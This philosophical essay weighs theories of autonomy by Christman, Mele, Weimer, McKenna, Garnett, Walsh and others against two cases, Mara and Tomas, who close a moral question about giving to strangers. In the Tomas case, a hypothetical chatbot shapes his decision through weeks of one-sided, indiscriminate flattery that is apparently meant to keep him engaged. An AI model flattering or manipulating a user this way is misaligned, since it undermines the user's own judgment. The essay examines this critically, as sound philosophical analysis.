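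By 1988 Dworkin himself had come to think that autonomy was the capacity to ask whether one wants to be moved by one's present reasons. He argued that a manipulator damages that capacity rather than any particular endorsement. Vice replies that an unused capacity gives a person no real control over their life. The capacity view also fits closure awkwardly, since Mara and Tomas can both still ask whether they were right to stop but have resolved not to.

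### Christman's three conditions

Harmony among a person's desires proved little to John Christman either, since manipulators can produce it. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, therefore considered the person's attitude to how a desire developed. Alfred Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, lists his conditions for being autonomous with respect to a desire:

1. The person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
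2. Factors that inhibit self-reflection did not produce this lack of resistance, and would not have produced it.
3. The self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Mara could have observed how she came to want to stop thinking about what she owes to strangers. Over a couple of years, she noticed that new articles were repeating old ones, and she let her interest fade. She meets the first condition, and nothing in her story suggests that she fails the other two.

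Tomas didn't resist either, but he probably wasn't paying attention, since few people watch themselves losing the wish to think. So the second half of the first condition applies, and the assistant has to work out what he would have done if he had noticed in the fourth week how much he enjoyed hearing that he had understood. Nobody knows whether he would have been embarrassed or thought it natural.

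Tomas seems to fail the second condition. Christman's later chapter, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, gives examples of factors that distort reflection: drugs that prevent settled concentration, torture or intimidation that keeps a person from considering alternatives, and an education that severely limits the chance to raise questions. Nightly praise is closest to the narrow education, though it is not much like any of these. It makes further thought seem unnecessary but doesn't stop anyone from thinking. Whether Tomas fails the condition depends on whether this counts as inhibiting self-reflection, which is a matter of interpretation.

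Christman deliberately kept the third condition weak. He required only that a person's beliefs contain no manifest inconsistency and that their preferences be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He didn't require objectively good reasons, because autonomy would then no longer depend on the judgments that real people make. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that this requirement fails at any strength, because minimal standards of rational self-appraisal face fatal counterexamples and stronger ones exclude people who seem autonomous. Tomas easily meets the minimal standard. He may have a false belief about why the chatbot praised him, but that wouldn't violate the third condition, which excludes only self-deception, because the chatbot would have misled him.

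Christman also denied that any kind of influence destroys autonomy in itself. For every process that supposedly does, he thought he could imagine someone who autonomously wants their choices formed that way. Suppose Tomas had begun by telling the chatbot that he accepted the case for giving but kept losing his nerve, and had asked it to praise him until he stopped wavering. The six weeks of praise would then have been a means he had chosen. So an assistant can't settle whether his decision was his own just by finding flattery in the transcript. It also needs to know whether he asked for the flattery and understood what he was asking for.

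### Alice's experiment

Mele objected that conditions on how a desire develops can't be enough for autonomy, because a person can lose control of a desire that began as their own. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) retells Mele's main example. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful reflection to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience certain effects directly. After succeeding, she learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised, rationally judges that she should get rid of the craving at once, and finds that she can't. She no longer possesses the desire autonomously, even though she developed it autonomously. In 1993 Mele proposed a further necessary condition to deal with such cases. To possess a desire autonomously over some period, a person must either be able to shed it or not rationally judge it best to do so.

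The same can happen with closure. Suppose a woman decides, for good reasons, to stop thinking about whether she was right to break with her brother, and trains herself to turn to something else whenever he comes to mind. Ten years later he is ill and she wants to think about it again, but her training keeps pulling her attention away. Although the decision to stop was hers, her inability to start again isn't. An assistant that checked Mara's decision only once, on the day she made it, could miss such a change.

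Mele distinguished a third aspect of autonomy, a desire's influence on what the person does. This aspect bears on the irrevocable trust. Christman counts the inability to carry out one's plans as a loss of freedom rather than of autonomy. Weimer disagrees because people live through what they do as well as what they think. He thinks full autonomy in an area of life includes being able to act on one's values there. On his view, the trust threatens Mara's future autonomy over her savings even if her mind remains entirely free.

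An example in one of Mele's footnotes is closer to healthy closure than the heroin examples are. After pranks by spectators, a sprinter has adopted a policy of ignoring shouts at the starting line unless she sees that something is blocking her path. A shout gives her a weak, passing desire not to run, and she runs anyway. Mele doesn't see how that desire makes her any less autonomous in running. Her policy settles in advance how she will treat shouts but, like the resolutions Holton defends, it makes an exception for something that would matter, in this case an obstacle in her path.

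Christman (1993) replied to Mele in *Defending Historical Autonomy*. He widened the theory to cover values and character traits as well as desires. He also suggested that defects in a person's motivation have more to do with "positive freedom", the power to put one's desires to good effect, than with autonomy. He had told Mele privately that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present, whereas the 1991 conditions had required it only of past or imagined reflection. Mele called this a step in a promising direction.

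Christman admitted in the same reply that two problems remained. First, his test still relied on what the person would have done, and he called hypothetical conditions "notoriously problematic" because irrelevant accidents could affect the imagined situation. Whether Tomas would have resisted in the fourth week may depend on how he had slept, or on whether his daughter rang that evening. Second, people can feel differently about a trait and about how they got it. Christman's example was someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates their crotchety teacher's methods. Tomas could likewise resent having been flattered and still be grateful for where it led him.

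### Learning how it happened

Christman's later theory deals with the piano teacher by asking whether the person accepts the trait in light of its history, rather than whether they accept the history itself. He imagines a revolutionary who is still devoted to the cause only because people once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt. He calls the relevant reaction *alienation*, which means feeling negatively about the trait, experiencing it as a constraint, and wanting to repudiate and change it.

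The full version appeared in his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*, and Quante (2012) quotes it in *Autonomous by default*. It applies to a person's basic values and commitments. The person must be competent to form effective intentions based on the commitment and have a general capacity to reflect critically on it. It also requires that, if they reflected on the commitment at length, in a variety of conditions and with an adequate description of the processes that produced it, they would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of their life. No distorting factors may constrain this imagined reflection.

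Much depends on what counts as an adequate description of how Tomas reached his decision. If he were told, truthfully, that he spent six weeks discussing a serious moral argument and came to accept it, he would feel no alienation. Gloor's discussion suggested asking whether the chatbot would have praised the opposite answer too. If it would have, learning this might make Tomas feel sick, and on Christman's theory that reaction would count against the decision being his own.

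Tomas might also shrug, say that people hear good arguments from flatterers all the time, and ask the assistant to get on with the trust. Weimer sees a general weakness here, because someone's present psychology determines how they would react to their history, and a thorough enough manipulation would also shape that reaction. Christman made almost the same point in 1991 against Robert Young, who held that people are autonomous if they would still identify with a desire after learning where it came from. Christman wrote that strong enough conditioning could make the identification survive the discovery. He guards against this by requiring that nothing distort the reflection, so the verdict on Tomas again depends on whether praise distorts it.

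Quante objects instead that "alienation" is ambiguous. It may mean any failure to embrace a trait wholeheartedly, or a rejection so vehement that the person can barely function. If the milder kind is enough to defeat autonomy, Christman demands as much as he accused Frankfurt of demanding. If only the severe kind counts, as Quante thinks the most charitable reading implies, the condition is too weak. Tomas might feel foolish for a week after reading the transcript and then carry on, which would not be severe alienation. Quante also denies that people lose autonomy by judging their own traits harshly, because such judgment exercises the capacity that makes them autonomous.

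Quante proposes that we stop searching for a complete list of positive conditions for autonomy. He thinks we should presume that adults are autonomous and examine a particular case only when someone can give sufficient reasons for doubt. *Disputing Autonomy (2008)* supports this change by arguing that theories such as Christman's and Mele's cannot easily explain how people attribute autonomy to one another in practice. In *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, Pugh (2020) warns against demanding either too much or too little for autonomy, and Quante's presumption mainly guards against demanding too much. Mara is presumed autonomous because nobody has a reason to doubt it. There is a reason to examine Tomas's case, because a single flattering source came just before an irrevocable transfer, but the assistant would still need some way to conduct the examination.

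### Going round a person's judgment

According to Weimer, the central condition of Mele's own theory, in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, is that a person does not hold a value autonomously if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacities for control over their mental life, and if the bypassing has left them practically unable to shed it. The theory doesn't rely on what people would say about their past. The capacities may be fairly modest, and include being able to assess and revise one's values and to identify with values after informed, critical reflection. A person is *practically unable* to shed a value when their psychological make-up prevents them from creating the conditions in which they could drop it, and those conditions won't arise any other way.

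Mele allows two exceptions. A value produced by a process that bypassed a person's capacities can still be their own if they arranged for this to happen. It can also be their own if they have, or used to have, other values that would support identifying with it, as long as those values don't come from the same kind of interference.

Mara meets this condition because she used her own critical capacities. The first part is hard to apply to Tomas. He read arguments, objected to some of them and changed his mind on a few points, which means much of the influence passed through his judgment. But the praise raised his confidence without giving him any reason to think the view was true. Mele's condition is clear about values that a brainwasher installs overnight, but much less clear about a value that came partly from argument and partly from praise. If Tomas had also felt guilty for twenty years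 about how little he gave away, the second exception might cover him anyway.

He can probably still give up the view, too. Six weeks is not long, and one serious talk with his daughter might be enough. Mele's condition disqualifies a value only if both parts hold, so being able to give up the view would be enough to keep it from being disqualified. Closure complicates this, because people sometimes drop a view when somebody gives them a reason to doubt it. If Tomas lives alone and talks mainly to his assistant, telling it never to raise the subject could make a view he can give up this week very hard to give up by next year. Mele's condition might still not apply then, because it covers only an inability that results from the bypassing, and this difficulty would result from his own instruction.

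The clearest examples of bypassing are unlike Tomas's six weeks. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) imagines manipulators who give an exceptionally kind woman the values of a ruthless killer overnight. He is writing about responsibility, which is related to autonomy but not the same, and argues that a person isn't responsible for an action when several conditions hold. One is that recent manipulation they didn't consent to has suddenly and radically changed a system of values that had for years kept them from even wanting to act that way. Tomas changed gradually, he came back every evening of his own accord, and his old values never ruled out giving to strangers. These differences don't prove that his decision is his own, since Mele describes only one way in which responsibility can fail, but they mean that intuitions about overnight brainwashing give little guidance about a persuasive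 chatbot.

### Bad beginnings

Mikhail Valdman (2011), in *Autonomy, History, and the Origins of Our Desires*, rejects the popular view that a desire's autonomy depends crucially on how it was formed. On his "agent-engagement" theory, a desire is a person's own if and only if they have decided, through deliberation, that it is worth keeping and acting on. Weimer (2014), in *Autonomy and History*, replies that both views require too much, because many autonomous desires lack proper origins, this kind of deliberation, or both. For example, someone who grew up by the sea and loves it may never have asked whether that love is worth keeping. Weimer revises Mele's account so that a desire can become one's own in several ways.

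On Valdman's view, a conviction that a person acquired through manipulation can still become their own. Suppose the chatbot flattered Tomas into generosity, and over the next year he read the philosophers Mara has read, argued with his sister, and decided to stand by his view. It would then be his, whatever the chatbot had done. Vice is similarly hopeful about desires that other people imposed, provided that the person can still criticise and change them. Someone who stops deliberating gives up this chance to make the conviction or desire their own.

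Valdman's condition is strict when applied to the desire to stop, though, because hardly anyone deliberates about whether to go on deliberating. Mara may simply have realised one spring that she was done. If she never asked herself whether being done was a good idea, her desire to stop isn't autonomous on Valdman's account, although her moral view is. Weimer's more flexible theory at least allows that a desire to stop which grew out of years of honest argument can be hers without further deliberation. That seems the better verdict, because otherwise a test for autonomous closure would fail most of the people who close questions well.

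### Old arguments and new ones

A condition in Weimer's 2009 article separates Mara from Tomas more clearly. The article introduces it with a second addict, Beth, who has exceptional willpower and access to good treatment, so she could give up heroin if she judged it best. But she never makes that judgment, because she thinks only about her next dose. If she tried to reflect, she would either lose focus or conclude irrationally that everything was under control. She meets Mele's 1993 condition, yet is as stuck as Alice. Someone who has closed a question badly is more like Beth than like Alice, since they aren't struggling to get out.

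Being unable to change one's mind isn't enough, though, to show a lack of autonomy. When Martin Luther declared that he could do no other, his inability to abandon his views didn't make them any less his own. Weimer therefore requires that the person be disposed and able to review the value rationally if disturbing or unexpected evidence calls for it, and able to drop the value if the review concludes that they should. Until such evidence turns up, they can run on "auto pilot" for years. But suppose that on the night before his hearing Luther had seen reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages on which his views depended. If he had been unable to take that in, we would begin to doubt that he was in control of his convictions. Weimer notes that Luther reportedly said he would retract if Scripture or clear reason convinced him otherwise.

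Whether a person needs to review an argument depends on what they have already considered. Luther could dismiss an argument for indulgences without rethinking it because he had already studied and rejected it. A follower with the same views but much less learning might need to stop and consider it. Mara is in Luther's position. She has already answered, or decided to live with, nearly everything her assistant could say against her view, so her instruction keeps out little that she needs. For Tomas, the philosophers' defences of a parent's special duties may be entirely new, so the same instruction keeps out far more.

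Weimer allows that evidence a person should have considered when forming a value may need different treatment. Perhaps it shows that they were less autonomous in forming the value, rather than calling for a review when it later reaches them. This alternative doesn't help Tomas much, because he could have found the objections in any library.

The harder question is who decides what calls for a review. Richard Arneson let people set their own threshold, as long as they would reconsider it if surprising evidence cast doubt on it. Weimer tests this by supposing that Alice resolves to reconsider her experiment only if her husband asks her to, because she doesn't trust her own judgment on heroin. If she learns that he has become an addict himself, she ought to rethink the arrangement. But if she learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought, that obviously calls for a review too,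 even though it has no direct bearing on her husband. Weimer concludes that the threshold has to be objective, though he doesn't say where it lies.

An objective threshold is a problem for anyone who wants a procedural test, because deciding that an argument about duties to one's children warrants a review means judging that the argument has some merit. Evidence about the process, such as the chatbot's tendency to agree with everybody, is safer because it warrants a review whether or not Tomas is right about strangers.

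### Examining someone who has stopped

Under Christman's 1991 conditions, acceptance doesn't count if it results from factors that inhibit self-reflection. With most desires, such a factor is separate from the desire, like a drug or a threat. But acting on a desire to stop reflecting also inhibits reflection. If the assistant treats that as disqualifying, everyone who acts on such a desire fails the test, including Mara. If it doesn't, it has to disregard the fact that Tomas has stopped reflecting, which may be part of what keeps him from noticing what happened to him.

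The assistant could avoid this by considering only the reflection that came before the decision. That fits Christman's wording, which concerns how the desire developed, but the evidence is usually poor. Mara's assistant has only her word that she spent years reading and arguing. Tomas may have a transcript on another company's servers, and he has his memory of being persuaded by good arguments. Christman required only that a person be able to reflect on their motives under normal conditions, and added that someone who needs therapy to do this needs therapy to be autonomous. By the same reasoning, Tomas may need a friend to go through the transcript with him.

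Or the assistant could consider what the person would think if they reflected now. With an ordinary desire, it can often ask the person to reflect and see what they conclude. The pianist, for example, can think about the old teacher over lunch. Tomas has refused to do the equivalent, so the assistant can only guess, and the guess is subject to the accidents that worried Christman. Quante asks whose standards should govern this imagined reflection. Using his present standards, Tomas would probably think for a minute and confirm his decision, but if the assistant applies general standards of good sense, the result may no longer be about Tomas.

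Even if a person agrees to reflect on a decision, doing so might change it. Christman describes a woman who tells her partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of their long relationship. Her partner will be shaken even if she concludes that she is more committed than ever, and Christman thinks something similar can happen within one mind. If the assistant took Mara back through the history of her decision and she began to waver, it couldn't easily tell whether her decision was already weak or the questioning had weakened it.

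Asking someone how they came to stop deliberating is at least less intrusive than reopening the moral question. Before setting up the trust, the assistant can ask Tomas whom he talked to and whether any of them disagreed with him, and he can answer without arguing about what he owes to strangers. If he refuses, that proves nothing, since many people dislike being questioned about their reasons. But he couldn't reasonably refuse by saying he had already thought this through, because the question is about his own past and he may never have considered it.

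### Tomas's arguments

If the chatbot invented a famine, or falsely told Tomas that his children had said they didn't want his money, his decision would lack procedural independence, and the assistant would have good reason not to act on it. The case is harder if the chatbot told him nothing false. It may have given him the arguments Mara read, answered his objections fairly, and added each night that few people were brave enough to face such things. Tomas did use his judgment, though the material was one-sided and the chatbot flattered him. Much the same is true of a student with one charismatic teacher, or a child in a devout home, and a theory that disqualified all of them would count few adults as autonomous.

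The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can be autonomous in general but not with respect to one particular trait, as with some addicted smokers. By the same reasoning, Tomas might own his moral view without owning his decision to stop examining it. The arguments he heard were for giving to strangers. As far as anyone knows, he heard none for the claim that he had thought about the question long enough, and the praise probably convinced him of that. This counts against his decision to stop more than against his view, but it isn't decisive, because nobody gave Mara an argument for stopping either.

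## Cases that pull the tests apart

Comparing Tomas with Mara is a poor way to test theories of autonomy because they differ in so many ways. If he seems to own his decision less than she owns hers, any of these differences could be the reason. Philosophers avoid this problem by inventing people who differ in only one respect. Readers' reactions to these invented people are weak evidence about which differences matter, since philosophers often disagree about the same case.

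### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's best-known case concerns two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth (not the addict in Weimer's example) is just as talented, but she decided after years of careful thought that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Ordinary persuasion fails, so he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm for work. She supposes that she had grown tired of her old life without noticing, reflects on her new values, and embraces them wholeheartedly.

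A hierarchical test gives the same result for Ann and Beth, because Mele made Beth match Ann in everything such a test examines. Yet he finds it hard not to see Beth as unfree in an important part of her life. If he is right, the difference must lie in how she got her values, and only a historical test can detect it. Frankfurt accepted the opposite conclusion. Mele quotes him as saying that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that fits well with the rest of his mind, for judging his responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way".

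Michael McKenna has defended Frankfurt's side at length, although he remains undecided. He imagines Suzie Instant, whom a god creates instantly as a healthy thirty-year-old with a full set of false memories. She believes she has worked on her character for years and is proud of it. In another world, the same god creates a Suzie who starts as a fertilised egg, grows up normally, and matches Suzie Instant exactly at thirty. Both face the same choice and choose alike. If the second Suzie acts freely, McKenna thinks it looks arbitrary to call Suzie Instant unfree merely because her causes took an instant instead of thirty years. We can also suppose that both Suzies match Ann, and therefore Beth. Anyone who calls Beth unfree then has to say the same of Suzie Instant or explain the difference.

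McKenna also gives three reasons why Beth might seem unfree even if she isn't. Ann is responsible for more than Beth is, since she shaped her own character as well as acting on it. The dean has wronged Beth, and we may be reluctant to say anything that seems to overlook this. Sympathy can also be a good reason to be lenient with someone who does deserve blame. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) considers a version in which manipulators turn Beth into a psychological copy of the murderer Charles Manson. He thinks blame is a response to the ill will people show. If Beth knowingly injures you to get what she wants, you can see how little she cares about your welfare without knowing how she came to be like that.

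These are good arguments about blame, but nobody wants to blame Tomas. The assistant has to decide whether to make his decision permanent, and for that purpose the wrong the dean did to Beth matters more than whether she is now responsible for her actions. Suppose that a week after the brainwashing she asks her assistant to permanently block every message from her old friends. Even if she asks freely, an assistant that complied would be completing the change the dean forced on her.

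McKenna also concedes that history matters in some cases, and he thinks every theory has to concede this, including those on Frankfurt's side. Someone who freely gets drunk and then drives home is responsible for the drive, even if he can no longer control what he is doing, but someone equally drunk because others force-fed him two bottles of tequila isn't. In such cases, a person's freedom at the later time derives from their freedom at an earlier one. The dispute concerns only acts whose freedom doesn't derive from anything earlier.

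Closure that has lasted for years is often derivative in this way. If Tomas eventually loses the ability to think seriously about the question, his silence will be his own only if the decision to close it was his own. So under any of the theories, an assistant that meets someone long after they closed a question has to look back at least as far as that decision. The theories disagree about whether it must also look at what produced the decision.

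Beth matches Ann only because Mele stipulates it. Tomas doesn't match Mara, and most of the objections she has answered would be new to him. A more thorough test of present reasoning than Frankfurt's might therefore distinguish Tomas from Mara without appealing to the past. Beth's case shows that such a test could fail in principle, but not how often real manipulation leaves so little trace.

### What ordinary people say about manipulated agents

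Arguments from cases like Beth's begin with the claim that we can see she isn't free, so it matters who shares that judgment. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments to find out which features of manipulation lead people to excuse its victims.

In the first experiment, 480 Americans recruited online each read one version of one of six stories. In one story, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee as part of a plan to kill a man called Cedric. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill somebody, so he deliberately knocks a table into Cedric, who hits his head and dies. In the comparison version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman does the same thing because he would rather kill someone than be scalded. Participants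 rated their agreement that he exercised free will from 1 to 7. Across the six stories, the average rating was 2.64 for characters who were manipulated and 5.62 for those who were not.

The pill and the pigeon differ in several ways, so the later experiments varied one feature at a time. It made no significant difference whether a human or an animal started the events, whether a human did so deliberately, or whether he foresaw what the second person would do. In the last experiment, the manipulator intended the death in both versions. The average free will rating was 2.78 when he implanted the wish to kill and 5.23 when he only changed the other person's surroundings. Murray and Lombrozo conclude that bypassing someone's own mental processes reduces their perceived responsibility the most, which fits Mele's emphasis on bypassing.

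This doesn't show that people care about history as such. An earlier study by Sripada, which Murray and Lombrozo summarise, suggested that people excuse a manipulated killer because they think that the killing doesn't reflect who he truly is and that the manipulator distorted his information. This is compatible with Frankfurt's view, since both are faults in the killer's condition when he acts. In the three experiments in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?* (2020), Taylor and Maranges found that a substantial number of participants did not hold agents with manipulation in their histories responsible. They reach a different conclusion, that ordinary thinking is historical "to some extent", which seems about right if participants were divided.

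Surveys like these can show whether a reaction is widely shared and what causes it. If people excuse Beth only because they imagine her as dazed, her case is a much weaker objection to Frankfurt. But majority opinion can't settle whether Beth is free, any more than it could settle what Mara owes to strangers. The participants were also judging people who killed, mostly for reasons nobody could share, and those cases are very different from that of Tomas, whom a chatbot praised into being generous. The chatbot's arguments changed what Tomas had to think about, much as a change in his surroundings would, while its praise worked slightly more like the pill.

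According to Murray and Lombrozo, Feltz found that people excuse someone less when a brain tumour produced the desire than when another person implanted it. If so, people's view of Tomas may depend on whether they think the chatbot meant to change his mind, even though his reasoning would be equally good or bad either way. This is another reason for an assistant to be cautious about relying on such reactions.

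### People with no past

Suzie Instant also raises the question of whether historical tests should require a good history or only the absence of a bad one. Mele considered this in relation to responsibility in 2025. His own instant adult, Athena, comes into existence by magic with beliefs, desires and values, and can drop any of them at will. He also describes "minutelings", cloned bodies that scientists keep unconscious for years and then supply with a copy of a real person's psychology, including memories. A minuteling lives for at most a minute, long enough to make one decision.

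If Athena could be responsible for the first thing she does, then nobody needs a good history to be responsible. Mele takes no position on whether she could be, or on whether she is even possible. (On Donald Davidson's theory of the mind, a creature that appeared from nowhere would have no thoughts.) But he thinks it is safest to require only the absence of a bad history. Stories of overnight brainwashing support that requirement, but it would take further argument to show that people also need a good history.

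Mele tests a stronger requirement from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that responsible people must see themselves as fair targets for praise and blame, and must base this view on appropriate evidence. He imagines Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Overnight, surgeons implant the opposite belief. The next morning Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and this time thinks he deserves some credit. Few readers will deny him credit on the grounds that surgeons implanted the belief.

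McKenna doubts that the weaker requirement is enough. He imagines a variant of Ann who absorbed her professor parents' values as a child and never examined them. Nobody forced those values on her, so her history contains nothing bad, but brainwashing her would still undermine her freedom. McKenna's explanation is that she would lose the opportunity to shape her values for herself, which she had even though she never used it. The reason can't be that she would lose a character she had built, because she never built one. If McKenna is right, having had that opportunity is part of what makes a person free, and Suzie Instant, who never had it, isn't free after all.

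Mele uses a case about a child to support the opposite conclusion. Mickey is a nice little boy who is only now becoming old enough to be held responsible. While he sleeps, manipulators give him a little rascal's values, and in the morning he is gleefully unkind to a playmate. McKenna has argued that children this young get their starting values by dumb luck, so the manipulation shouldn't matter. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey, partly because he probably wouldn't have been unkind without the manipulation.

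For closure, the choice between these requirements determines who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a man from a secular home has hardly thought about God and regards the matter as closed. If the test required a history of inquiry, his closure wouldn't count as his own, and neither would most people's. Under McKenna's milder condition, it would count if he'd had a real chance to think about the matter. McKenna admits that even this may exclude many people, since it isn't clear how many have such a chance or know enough to use it well.

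The man may also be unable to show that he had a chance to hear the other side. To an assistant, a new user is a little like Suzie Instant, because it can't check the thirty years of history the user reports. If it required evidence of a good history, it would have to turn away nearly everyone, including Mara. A policy of objecting only to evidence of a bad history would let it help anyone who didn't mention the chatbot. This second policy is easier to defend when the request is reversible. For an irrevocable trust, it seems reasonable to at least ask whether the person has had a chance to hear the other side.

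### Indoctrination that uses the person's own reasoning

Beth's brainwashers bypassed her reasoning, but indoctrination can also work through reasoning. Its victims may consider objections, answer them competently, and endorse their beliefs whenever they reflect on them. Mirja Pérez de Calleja argued in 2019 that the main accounts of autonomy miss this kind of indoctrination, and that a theory of autonomy also needs an emotional condition.

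A hypothetical case shows why feelings might matter. A young woman in a close congregation reads the critics of her faith and replies to them well. Nobody lies to her or forbids her any book. But she knows that she would lose everyone she loves if a critic ever convinced her, and she always finds a reply before that happens. Her wholehearted endorsement counts in her favor on a hierarchical test, as do her years of reflection on a historical one.

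In defense of the older theories, Christman could count her dread as a factor that inhibits reflection, and Weimer could ask whether she would be able to give up her faith if a review counted against it. But both replies add a condition about emotion without calling it one, and both face the difficulty that almost everyone dreads some conclusions. Mara, for example, would hate to discover that she had deprived her children for nothing. A condition about emotion has to allow for that much fear, or it will disqualify anyone who has acted on a serious belief.

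The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a case of Paul Benson's that also involves a woman whose reasoning is intact. She is excitable, passionate and prone to outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician whom she trusts, treats her as mentally unstable, and the science of the day supports him. She has good reason to believe them, and concludes that her own judgment is worthless. Benson thinks she lacks autonomy because she has lost her sense of being fit to answer for what she does. Someone in her position might well ask an assistant to treat a question as settled because she believes she isn't competent to think about it.

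Tomas has the opposite problem, since the chatbot taught him to trust himself too much. Carolyn McLeod's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, covers both errors. She holds that autonomy requires justified self-trust, which people who overestimate their competence lack. This condition would be useful for judging closure, because deciding to stop largely means trusting the thinking one has already done. But it makes the test slightly substantive, because someone has to judge how competent Tomas is.

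Garnett, in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, looks at the influencer's intentions instead. He describes a kind of freedom that means not being subject to a foreign will. Somebody who gets you to do something does not subject you to their will if you could understand what they intended and how they meant to achieve it, and wouldn't reject it if you knew. Your acceptance also mustn't come from the same sort of subjection. A hypnotist you hire to stop you smoking meets this condition, but most hard-sell salesmen don't. When influence doesn't meet it, Garnett says, the degree of subjection depends on how strongly you would reject the other person's intention, how much they raised the chance of your doing what they wanted, and how specific their aim was.

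Garnett treats independence as a matter of degree because parents and teachers shape everybody. He compares graduates of two imaginary schools. Indoctrination High instils its doctrines as final truths, so its teachers have a very specific aim and can be almost sure that their pupils will still act on those doctrines decades later. Enlightened College wants its pupils to believe whatever is true and trains them to criticise what it teaches, so its teachers can't predict what those pupils will end up believing. Both schools influence their pupils deliberately, but only the first leaves them with too little independence for a good life.

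On this account, closing a question gives a past influence more control. While Tomas keeps an open mind, the chatbot has made his future conduct only somewhat more predictable. When he closes the question, he becomes more like a graduate of Indoctrination High, although he completes the process himself.

On Garnett's third variable, Tomas is less subject to anyone's will if the chatbot would have praised the opposite view just as warmly, because then nobody was steering him towards strangers in particular. Whoever built the chatbot probably wanted him to keep talking and didn't mind what he concluded, which is a much less specific aim than a charity would have had if it had programmed the chatbot to win him over. This is awkward because indiscriminate flattery also counts against his decision as a piece of reasoning. But Garnett's account explains what is wrong with domination, and it shouldn't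 have to explain everything that can go wrong with a decision.

It also restrains the assistant. Garnett's example is a religious fundamentalist who cares more about keeping her faith than about fitting her beliefs to the evidence. Forcing atheist arguments on her, however rational, would subject her to a foreign will. Mara has told her assistant not to reopen the question. If it kept slipping good counterarguments into conversations about her tax return, hoping to change her mind, it would be doing to her what critics accuse the chatbot of doing to Tomas, even though its arguments would be better.

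### Choosing not to choose

The cases so far concern where a decision came from. Substantive theorists think that some decisions aren't a person's own whatever their origin, and their standard examples are people who give up choosing, such as the willing slave and Thomas Hill's deferential wife. The wife gladly buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and counts those she has as less important than his. He doesn't defer to her about other things in return.

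A woman who has fully accepted oppressive norms passes Frankfurt's test easily, because she seems to have no mixed feelings. She may pass Christman's too. Benson's example is an eighteen-year-old student who does well, has many friends, and spends a great deal of time and money on her appearance because she feels bad about not having "the right look". She has internalized the fashion industry's norms so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had watched herself absorbing them. Natalie Stoljar argues against tests that rely on self-confidence, on the grounds that people who have fully accepted such norms are often very confident in defending them. The best argument for a substantive test is that procedural tests rely on the person's own point of view, which oppression may have shaped.

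Marina Oshana judges autonomy by a person's circumstances rather than their values. She holds that autonomous people have actual power over the important affairs of their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that the deferential wife isn't autonomous "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". By the same reasoning, a released prisoner who longs to go back to jail is autonomous until he returns. Applied to closure, her test concerns who will be in control afterwards rather than Tomas's state of mind. Someone who gives away their savings but keeps a home and a pension is still in charge of most of their life, unlike someone who signs over everything to a group that will then decide where they live.

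Procedural theorists object that substantive tests count only approved ways of life as free, and that they confuse governing oneself with governing oneself correctly. Substantive tests also invite paternalism, and Oshana accepts that strong intervention is sometimes necessary to protect a person's autonomy from their own conduct. It can also be disrespectful to tell a competent woman who has considered her situation that her opinion of it doesn't count. These objections are strongest when a machine that talks to millions of people applies the test, since one list of acceptable lives would then apply to all of them.

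Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, tries to address the worry about oppression without such a list. She keeps two procedural conditions. The first is competence, the ability to assess one's own life without outside forces or illness taking over. The second, authorisation, connects the choice to the person. Here she adopts Andrea Westlund's idea that people must be able to engage with points of view other than their own. They have to see their choice as a choice, but they don't have to answer every critic or value independence. Walsh adds that both conditions apply at many moments: when the person made the choice, while they keep to it, and in the future.

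Looking back over a person's life can reveal pressures that a single interview would miss. A student who picks nursing at eighteen may weigh the alternatives sensibly, but after a childhood in which everyone praised her for looking after a sick sibling. Walsh concludes that the choice may be less autonomous than it looks, not that it isn't the student's own. Looking forward, Walsh allows people to defer to a husband or a god for the rest of their lives, as long as they could still see that they might do otherwise. She rules out slavery because, as John Stuart Mill argued, a person who sells himself gives up all later use of his freedom.

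Walsh admits that the method is messy, yields no exact level of autonomy, and still depends on people's own assessments, which oppression may have distorted. A committed substantive theorist will say that this last admission concedes the argument. Garnett, in a later article that Walsh quotes, calls the lives of deferential wives "not so much self-authored as ghost-written", and thinks such lives are open to criticism even when the women chose them autonomously. One can agree with him and still deny that an assistant should act on the criticism.

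Walsh's conditions suggest that the assistant can ask how a person justifies the decision. She says that people who justify a choice only by appealing to someone else's conclusions aren't showing a capacity to manage their own lives. If Tomas can explain his decision only by repeating what the chatbot told him, that counts against the decision being his own. Mara can explain hers, although she would rather not do it again.

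The trust is not slavery on this view, because Mara gives up her money but keeps her ability to choose. Her instruction about the moral question is closer to slavery, though how close depends largely on how the assistant interprets it. She told it not to raise the subject. If she raises it herself in five years and the assistant refuses to discuss it, citing her instruction, it will have treated a choice she was still making as final and denied her its help in reconsidering it.

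## How law and institutions test binding decisions

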